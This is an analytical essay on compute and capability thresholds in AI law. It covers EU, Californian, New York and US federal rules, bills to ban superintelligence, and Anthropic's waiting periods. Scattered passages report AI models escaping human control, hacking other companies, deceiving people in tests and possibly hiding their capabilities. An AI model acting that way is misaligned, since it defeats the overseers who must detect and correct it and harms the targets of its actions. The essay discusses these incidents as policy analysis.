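| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | A public report on each new model; a safety framework from developers with revenue above $500 million | Report by the day of release |
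| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Similar to California | Report by the day of release, from 1 January 2027 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | A classified level of hacking ability | Nothing compulsory | Developers may offer access up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm across the European market or to public health, safety or rights. The resulting duties for developers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now demand information, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market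 access*.

The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, but accounts differ on when. Stan reports that it can do so before release, while Constantin reports that the model must already be on the market. The European Commission's *Article 92*, which creates the power, contains no such requirement. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market, which supports Constantin's reading. On that reading, a developer must assess its own model during training, but the Commission can't test the model to check the result until customers have it.

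The exclusion may leave a larger gap for models that never reach customers. OpenAI did not plan to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so the Act may not have covered it, however much compute OpenAI had used.

In California, SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers anyone who has "trained or initiated the training" of a model above the compute threshold, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. But most of what the public learns comes at release, when the developer has to publish a report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that a large developer's report must include the results of any catastrophic risk assessments done under its safety framework and disclose whether outsiders took part. Large developers also have to send the state summaries of their assessments of risks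 from models they use internally, so the law does apply to some models before release.

Two earlier American measures placed more of their requirements before training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 1047 would have applied to models above the same threshold that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training began, developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing partly that a law based on size could give false reassurance, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

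American lawmakers have kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but moved the main duty from the start of training to the release of the model. This matters as much for the timing of safety measures as a change in the threshold would. If a training run takes 146 days to reach 10^26 operations, the law can impose duties at the start or the end of that period, and SB 53 mostly imposes them at the end.

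### Disputes over what counts

The dispute hypothesis predicts that people will contest a threshold when it has consequences. The number 10^25 is unambiguous, but people can dispute which calculations count toward it. As a general rule, the Commission says developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and it lists inclusions and exceptions.

Synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another, shows how much the details can matter. Suppose the model with 100 billion parameters, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, was trained partly on one trillion tokens that the developer selected from ten trillion written by a model with 400 billion parameters. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so writing all ten trillion took about 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

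- The Commission counts discarded data as well, so the total is 1.7 × 10^25 and the model is above the line.
- If developers could count only the tenth they kept, the total would be 9.8 × 10^24, just below it.
- If the synthetic data are publicly accessible, the Commission counts none of this work, and the total stays at 9 × 10^24.

The model is equally capable in each case. The Commission makes the last exception because it may be impossible to tell public synthetic data from other public text. It also accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so a developer could honestly report 9 × 10^24 when the true figure was 1.17 × 10^25.

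Distillation, in which a large model helps to train a smaller one, has already led to different readings of the rule. The Commission's list of exceptions includes the compute used to train the larger model. But *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, says that smaller variants will still count as general-purpose if the larger ones did. The firm's reading may rest on another part of the guidelines, which treats everything a developer builds from one main pretraining run as the same model. If specialists can read the rule in two ways, developers will be tempted to choose whichever reading suits them.

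Lawmakers and officials also changed some definitions shortly before duties began. The EU uses a lower compute threshold to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission raised it from 10^22 FLOP in its draft to 10^23 in the final version. The Commission published that version on 18 July 2025, fifteen days before the duties applied. It explained that its earlier examples had included research models from universities and nonprofits, which it did not think the law should cover.

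Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed amendments to it in March 2026, before it took effect. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute and also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million. The amendments replaced the spending test for large developers with a revenue test, which narrowed the group that has extra duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) defines a covered model under the amended law by a threshold of 10^26 operations alone.

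These changes fit the dispute hypothesis, though both have other reasonable explanations. Developers can comply more easily with two similar state laws than with two different ones. EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026 but kept the 10^25 threshold, which still appears in the 27 July 2026 version of the European Commission's *Article 51*.

The EU also has a sensible way to stop arguments from delaying safeguards. When a developer notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. But the developer has to prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It cannot use its safeguards as proof, because the Commission treats them as a way of meeting the duties, not a reason for exemption. The three-month argument in the earlier calculation would therefore cause no delay under this procedure, at least as the rules are written.

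### Whether the duties came in time

The EU's duties came late for models that already existed. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the figure in the worked example. Meta released the model in July 2024. The EU's duties began a year later, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year after that. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, three years after Llama 3.1 came out.

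The American threshold shows the same pattern over a shorter time. When the Biden administration set it at 10^26 operations in 2023, it was higher than every outside estimate of the compute used to train a model. Epoch AI later estimated that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, exceeded it. California's law took effect eleven months after that release, and New York's will take effect almost two years after it.

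The delay hypothesis, that people will wait because a threshold still looks distant, doesn't explain these gaps well. In Europe, the first models had crossed the compute threshold before the law was finished. Legislation, transition periods and the regulators' own preparations took up the time. Writing a threshold into law doesn't shorten the time regulators need to prepare.

Europe's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as AI in regulated products, depend on technical standards that tell companies how to comply, not on a compute threshold. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that lawmakers then postponed the rules, in some cases to August 2028. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, whose developers can follow a voluntary code of practice instead. That month,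 Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

The timing is much better for new models, because developers have to give notice as soon as they know a model will cross the compute threshold. In its guidelines, the Commission asks them to estimate total training compute before the main pretraining run starts, so they can give notice earlier than a capability threshold would allow.

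There is also some evidence for the focus hypothesis. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant developers had signed the code of practice and were carrying it out before fines became possible. The Commission's AI Office had also spent the year discussing risk assessments with them. OpenAI brought manipulation back into its risk assessments after the European and Californian rules required it. The Commission has an interest in describing its first year as a success, and the fixed date of 2 August 2026 may have done as much to focus developers as the compute threshold did. Still, the two probably work best together, because developers need to know both whether they are covered and when they must be ready.

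### Efficiency, distillation and compute at the time of use

The most serious objection to a compute threshold is that the same amount of compute produces more capable models every year. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in late 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later (10^26/3³), which is below every line in the table except the classified one. Large developers would probably still cross 10^25 because they train the biggest models. A dangerous model below the threshold would more likely come from a smaller company that reproduces the previous year's dangerous ability with less compute.

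Distillation makes this easier. Under the Commission's method, a large model's compute does not count toward the total for a small model trained with its help, even if the small model learns much of what the large one can do. New York would have done better to keep its original clause on distilled models, which was a good answer to this problem.

A fixed training-compute threshold also misses the compute a model uses after training. A model that writes a thousand times as much reasoning before it answers uses about a thousand times as much compute on the answer, but its training total is unchanged. The Commission's method counts reinforcement learning because it is part of training, while a limit based on pretraining loss does not.

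The rules leave a smaller gap for companies that modify someone else's model. The Commission treats them as the developer only if they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the model with 400 billion parameters, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold with its additional training alone and still not take on a developer's duties.

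### Changing the number or adding other tests

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that lawmakers can update them. The EU's law requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes.

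Efficiency gains are a reason to lower a compute threshold, since dangerous models can be trained with less compute than before. But Orrick points out that growing training runs will also bring more developers under the law, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Regulators with the same data could therefore move it in opposite directions, depending on whether they worry more about cheap dangerous models or about burdens on small companies.

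The EU's definition favours raising the compute threshold. The AI Act targets capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. This makes sense for a law about the leading edge of a market, but it suits safety less well, because a model that can help someone make a weapon does not become harmless when a better model appears.

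Capability tests could fill some of these gaps. The Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, but the developer's duties start only when the Commission informs it of the decision. This brings back the delays that a compute threshold avoids, because someone has to notice the model, test it and make a case for designating it. The European Commission's *Article 52* at least limits repeated challenges, since a developer must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider.

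California's $500 million revenue test keeps the heaviest duties off universities and start-ups, and revenue is easy to measure. But revenue indicates what a company can afford, not what its model can do. A small company with a distilled model could fall below both the compute and revenue thresholds.

### Voluntary review in the United States

The US federal government has gone furthest in replacing compute thresholds with capability thresholds. In June 2026 President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under it, agencies are to develop a classified test of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency is to decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model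 to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence or approval.

The White House met its August deadline for designing the framework but would not disclose its contents, according to The Next Web. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Secrecy has one good justification, which is that publishing a test of hacking ability would help developers train for it and might give attackers ideas. But secrecy also makes the threshold harder to prepare for. Developers can ask whether a model is covered, but outsiders cannot tell when a model has crossed the threshold or whether the government has moved it.

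Thirty days is also short, given that OpenAI's new safeguards for Astra took more than six weeks. If reviewers found a serious problem on the last day, the developer would have to delay the release or go ahead without a fix, and the order does not require a delay. According to Constantin, Greg Brockman told reporters that the government had asked for no changes to Astra, so OpenAI did not face that choice.

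Voluntary review has the advantage that it can happen earlier than the EU's compulsory evaluations. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said in May that developers frequently gave models with reduced or removed safeguards to its testing centre. American evaluators can therefore see what a model is capable of before release, if the developer agrees. European evaluators can insist on access, but they probably have to wait until the model is on the market.

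A developer that declines a voluntary review also takes a risk, because the government may still restrict its model. Forlini reports that in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before they became available again. This risk gives developers a reason to take part in a review even though the order does not require it.

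## Bills and campaigns aimed at superintelligence

Some campaigners and legislators want to ban developers from building superintelligence, at least for now. A reporting requirement triggered by a compute threshold would not satisfy them. But a ban has to define what it forbids, and draft laws define superintelligence in nearly as many ways as companies define AGI.

*Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposed a way for governments to avoid AGI. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, and the institute published a statement against superintelligence later that year, in October. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a British bill with the same aim that year. In November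 2026 Casar called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, and Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, warned of a tipping point.

| Proposal | What it concerns | What it would forbid | When | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | AI that significantly outperforms all people at essentially all cognitive tasks | Developing it | At once, until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Nobody named |
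| Aguirre's essay | AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence | Training with more than 10^27 FLOP, or running at more than 10^20 FLOP a second | Once governments agree | Governments |
| US bill | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Developing or deploying it, or any system with a "precursor" trait | Once enacted | A new federal department, and the courts |
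| British bill | AI that could seriously damage national security by overriding or evading human authorities | Developing it, with limits on its precursors | Once enacted | The courts, through new criminal offences |
| Casar's narrower ban | AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI | Letting this go on unchecked | Until people have better control | Not yet specified |
| Burnham's warning | AI that improves itself without human direction | Nothing yet | Talks leading to a summit in November 2027 | The G20 governments |

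### Bans that begin before the danger

The 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" on its safety and "strong public buy-in". Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) later quoted these words in a draft bill. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. More than 100,000 people eventually signed. The institute also published a poll of about 2,000 American adults, in which 64% wanted superhuman AI either delayed until it was proven safe or never developed. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation. But people can support a position in a poll without caring enough to change their vote, and the institute was campaigning for a ban when it published the results.

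The statement reverses the order of most safety triggers. Under an if-then commitment, developers keep building until someone shows that a model has crossed a threshold, so disputes over the evidence delay safeguards. The statement would impose the prohibition first and keep it in force while people dispute whether scientists have reached a consensus. Its weakness is that nobody has the job of deciding when there is a consensus, so in practice the ban could be permanent or could end whenever a government found it inconvenient.

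The US bill would also pause advanced AI development, and this pause has a clearer end. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had issued safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before development and get the department's approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Officials would not need to decide whether AGI was close before acting. But the delays to Europe's technical standards suggest that setting up the department and writing the rules could take much longer than legislators intend, which would prolong the pause.

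Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years. He opposed the bill, however, because its ban on superintelligence would be permanent and apply in only one country.

Aguirre instead uses compute as a stand-in for superintelligence. His training limit is ten times the threshold in Californian law, and a developer could tell in advance whether a planned run would exceed it. His second limit, on how fast a system runs, covers some of the compute that training thresholds miss. But like other compute thresholds, both limits would become less effective as algorithms became more efficient. Governments would have to keep lowering them, and each reduction would put more companies over the limits.

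### The end point and the steps before it

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026, the day Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, says it would cover any system that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people would call that AGI. Brockman thought OpenAI's Astra was already AGI, so on his view the bill would have outlawed a product that OpenAI released that same day. Someone who thinks AGI is ten years away could read the same definition as covering no existing system.

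The other half of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. These systems would be far more capable than those in the first half, and a ban on them alone would come too late. Testers can't find such an ability until a model has it, and a model that capable might be able to hide it. According to the summary, the new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but people might no longer be able to destroy one.

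The bill therefore also bans some AI systems that fall short of superintelligence. Del Schlangen explains in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Others, according to Roll Call, include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, and modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and deployment includes use inside a company.

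Schlangen objects that today's systems already have the traits the bill lists. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they wrote that current models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. The bill lists both abilities. People could argue over whether AI has "greatly" accelerated research, but the bill also covers automating research, without the word "greatly." Schlangen concludes that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw the systems that leading companies develop now.

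The objection is sound, and it also applies to other traits on the list. OpenAI has treated models as High in biology since July 2025 because they might help a novice make a known weapon. Models were deceiving people in tests before that. A court might read some of the traits narrowly, but a company facing criminal charges would not want to rely on that.

The sponsors respond in part that dangerous systems already exist. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, listed recent cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped human control and hacked into other companies. It also quoted these companies' past promises to stop if safeguards fell behind, and presented the bill as a way to hold them to those promises. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and that no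 other industry sets its own level of risk through voluntary commitments. The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the sponsors seem to expect companies to fix and keep some models.

This is a reasonable defence of the pause but a weaker one of the precursor ban, because it doesn't cover what would happen to a widely used product that already had one of the traits when the law took effect. The announcement also accused the companies of taking no meaningful steps to back up their promises. That was too strong for OpenAI, which had just stopped some of its training for two weeks.

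Any rule that acts early will overreach somewhat. In the earlier calculation, a trigger had to be set at 18% of the dangerous level to give developers ten months to prepare, so it would always catch models that were well short of dangerous. That is acceptable if crossing the threshold means extra tests or a report. Under the US bill, it could mean up to 20 years in prison and, for a company, what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." Combining an early threshold with such severe penalties causes more trouble than either would alone.

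Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Covering recklessness does help with timing, because a developer who knew that a training run might produce a forbidden system could break the law by ignoring that risk, and prosecutors wouldn't have to prove intent to build one. The penalty would therefore discourage developers from approaching the threshold even when nobody knew exactly where it was, much as a fine for each withheld chip could have worked in Barrett and Dannenberg's game. But it would also discourage harmless work, especially if the threshold were vague.

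The British bill is less strict about the early steps. It defines superintelligence by a system's ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities, as quoted in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, without any comparison to human intelligence. ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted the bill, describes it in *UK ASI Draft Bill* as prohibiting superintelligence while monitoring and restricting its precursors. This is the better design, at least in outline, because the duties can increase as a system gets closer to the prohibited point. Someone still has to choose which precursors to restrict and how much.

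### A ban on self-improvement

Casar's narrower proposal would ban a process, recursive self-improvement (RSI), rather than a finished system. He posted "Ban RSI" in November 2026, the day after METR published its estimate of how much progress at Anthropic had sped up. He then said in an interview that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be an important priority for the new Congress and might win some Republican support. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the broader bill, which, according to Reason, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

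A self-improvement ban has an advantage over a superintelligence ban, since it would apply to the route by which many people expect superintelligence to arrive. It is also the kind of specific development that Toner recommends naming. But there are several places to put the line, and none is comfortable:

- If the law forbade all use of AI in AI research, it would cover ordinary coding assistants, and every leading company would be in breach on the first day.
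- If it forbade only research without people, a company could comply by having one employee approve the machines' decisions.
- If it applied when AI had doubled the pace of progress, METR's estimate of 1.9 times would put Anthropic just below the line. An error of about 5% in the measurement would decide whether the company had broken the law.

The third version would also take effect late, because analysts can measure a change of pace only after it has happened. Legislators might do better to regulate something a company does at a known time, such as putting a new model to work on its successor. The waiting period in Dario Amodei's pacing plan works this way. It is easier for an inspector to check when a company gave its researchers a model than to check how much of their progress came from it.

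### Burnham's tipping point

Burnham used a threshold to argue for urgency without attaching any duty to it. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that he told MPs on 30 November that AI development might soon proceed with hardly any human involvement. He called that a tipping point because AI could then improve itself in ways that nobody could fully understand or be sure of controlling. Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) quotes him telling the MPs, "We're at the tipping point", meaning that AI could become a technology that causes significant harm. Within a single week, he and his office described the world as both near a tipping point and at one, because they were using the term for different things.

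Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails: people can tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check their work, and AI serves the public good. All four would be useful both before and after AI could improve itself, so governments could adopt them despite confusion about when that begins. But they would have no agreed response if AI did begin to improve itself.

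The G20 summit in Manchester is in November 2027. If task lengths double every four months, as on the curve used earlier, models would by then handle tasks eight times as long as they could when Burnham spoke. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, was to publish proposed international standards sooner, before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

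The forecast of a tipping point led to a negotiation, but the same announcement contained much more definite measures about a harm that had already happened. Burnham thought AI tools had probably helped attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. He ordered an investigation into the attack and asked for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The government would also consider extending its pending cyber security bill to its own services. That bill requires operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

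### Attention and adopted measures

Campaigners have been very good at getting attention. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* counts 125 British parliamentarians who signed ControlAI's statement between December 2024 and May 2026, 93 at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. About three staff did most of the work. Nearly half of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign did so after a meeting about the risk of extinction. The analysts belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they declare this conflict of interest.

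Supporters can fairly cite these figures as evidence that a vivid danger moves legislators. Others have used comparisons to make the danger vivid, such as a former British defence secretary who likened superintelligence to nuclear war in a commentary for RUSI, a defence research institute. But the politicians who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the message than the rest, and nobody briefed a similar group about AI's present harms to see how many would sign. The statement warns that superintelligent systems would compromise security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, but it does not call for prohibition, so the signatures do not show that 125 politicians would vote for a ban.

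The campaign also helped bring about two debates in the House of Lords. In one, on 29 January, Lord Hunt asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium (Hansard, 2026). In March, 11 MPs backed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the amendment may contain the first legal definition of superintelligence. The shutdown power would depend on a serious threat to infrastructure, national security or human life, so it doesn't need that definition. The Commons had not considered the amendment by May. In a PoliticsHome article, Sobel urged the Lords to take it up in the autumn, and TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that Lord Clement-Jones then proposed a kill switch there.

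An older British campaign indicates how long it can take to turn a campaign into law. Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, which sought the world's first binding national climate law, in May 2005. According to lgonza, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 64% of MPs signed a motion in support. The government announced a bill after 18 months, and it became law in November 2008. This successful campaign took three and a half years, on a subject most people already accepted. If AI task lengths kept doubling every four months, they would grow about 1,400-fold in that time.

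Members of the US Congress have also introduced bills on superintelligence, but none has passed. In September 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to evaluate advanced systems, including any approaching superintelligence. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, it gained one cosponsor from each party and was not debated on the Senate floor. A year later, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, but that it faced long odds in a Republican Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same risks, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reports that progressives also see the ban as a priority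 for Democratic presidential candidates, so it may influence the next election more than the present Congress.

Real incidents seem to have affected the timing more than the idea of superintelligence did. The 2025 statement had been available to Sanders for months, but he announced his bill less than two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that he referred to the breach. Sobel's article also cited an OpenAI incident. The campaigns had already given these legislators a proposal, and the incidents prompted them to act on it. This is close to what Kopp and colleagues recommend for climate policy, though the legislators asked for a ban on a future system when the incidents might have justified rules for present ones.

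### Whether talk of AGI helps companies

Some critics think this debate helps the companies it is supposed to restrain. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that people who promise a utopia from AI and people who warn of doom both exaggerate what it can do. In their view, both groups help sell the technology and draw attention away from present harms such as surveillance and bad working conditions. Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher and artist, argued in *Tech Policy Press* in 2025 that officials were planning for imminent AGI when most researchers doubted it was near, and that this suited the industry.

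Events have undermined the parts of these arguments that depend on AI being weak. A model that can break into the core of a well-protected operating system in half a day is dangerous however its maker advertises it. But companies can profit from talk of AGI even if the technology is powerful.

AI companies' talk of danger can also turn against them. TechRadar treats the British proposals as a sign that Sam Altman's "fear-based marketing" has backfired, and Sanders justified his bill by pointing out that the industry's leaders admit they are losing control. Companies still have access to government, though. By lgonza's count, British ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI, which mostly approached backbenchers.

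The worry about a race has better support. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and promised to keep America ahead of China. Because they both see superintelligence as decisive, Sanders wants to forbid it and Trump wants America to get there first. A threshold described as world-changing will attract both responses, and campaigners can't choose which one a government adopts. But Trump had long described AI as a race, so the campaigns against superintelligence probably did not cause his view.

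There is less evidence that these campaigns have drawn attention away from present harms, and Hoes and Gilardi found the same for public concern. In March 2026 Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress had passed a law to protect the public from AI, and the draft quoted the superintelligence statement among its reasons. Sanders used a warning about future AI to support a limit on data centres that companies were building that year, and the limit did not depend on a definition of superintelligence.

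## Safety measures adopted without a threshold

AI developers and regulators have also adopted safety measures without first deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold. Developers apply some of these measures at every release and others for a fixed number of days. Several more followed an accident. If thresholds cause delay, measures adopted without one are likely to come earlier.

### GPT-2 and learning from releases

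In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version with 124 million. The company worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model for almost nine months, although no accident had prompted the delay and no rule required it. In 2025, OpenAI linked this caution to its earlier belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later led policy research at the company, publicly disagreed. He said that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, as iterative deployment recommends. The sequence of releases fits his account better. If he is right, GPT-2 is a good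 example of a company acting early because it saw AI progress as continuous.

After later releases, OpenAI found kinds of misuse it had not expected. In 2022 the company wrote that it had first focused on political influence campaigns, but that the misuse it detected included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. A threshold written in 2019 would probably have covered influence campaigns but missed these other uses.

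Brundage also thought the 2025 account encouraged a dangerous habit of treating worries as alarmist and continuing to release models unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. A company with that habit would have released the full model in 2019, which OpenAI withheld while it lacked evidence either way.

In the same account, OpenAI listed what it might do if a model's risks became unacceptable. It could test the model in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the model had made rather than the model itself. These steps limit who can use an existing model, but they would not stop OpenAI from building a stronger one. OpenAI relied on the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework for decisions about whether to do that.

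### Anthropic's waiting periods

A company can also slow down for a fixed time, whatever its tests show. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Eventually, 1,386 people signed their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for a slowdown to give safety work time to keep up.

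*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a possible law and describes what Anthropic was already doing. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. It would also limit the speed of self-improvement and give the government power to block dangerous training or releases. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could lengthen the waiting period.

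Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation to competition and investor pressure. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects that included alignment.

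Forecasters quickly estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave median estimates from the AI Futures Project's modelling. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's takeoff model, so their results are not an independent check on Lifland's estimates.

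| Measure | Estimated delay, according to Lifland | Delay to superintelligence, according to Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining postponed by six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | No estimate |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, and 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same milestones | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

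The pretraining delay has little effect in the forecasting model because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates that effect. However, Anthropic's stated aim was to improve its AI model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned parameters a thief would need to run a copy. OpenAI prepared its new safeguards for Astra in a little over six weeks, so a delay of that length could be enough for one round of improvements even if it barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

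A waiting period works differently because it applies to each new model. Researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose capability doubles every d months along a smooth curve and the wait lasts w months. The best model available for research is then weaker than the newest one by a fraction

1 − 2^(−w/d).

If capability doubles every four months, the gap is about 8% for a 14-day wait, 29% for 60 days and 40% for 90 days. If it doubles every two months, the gaps are about 15%, 50% and 64%. The same waiting period therefore holds researchers back more when progress speeds up, even if nobody has noticed the change. This is an advantage over a trigger set for a slower pace, and it fits Amodei's description of the wait as a "control rod". The wait also avoids the weakness of a fixed calendar date because it begins whenever a model is ready.

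But the rule still contains a small threshold. Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", while Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic's own wait covers any model that "advances the frontier". A company that finished a slightly better model every month could argue that none was significantly better than the last, even if capability doubled over four months. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one to complete a full wait. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait covers every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous.

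This threshold has milder consequences than the one in the Sanders–Casar bill. A company that loses an argument over whether its model qualifies is delayed by only a few weeks or months, so it has less reason to fight over the definition. But the wait ends on schedule even if the safety team has found a serious problem, and someone would need a separate power to extend it.

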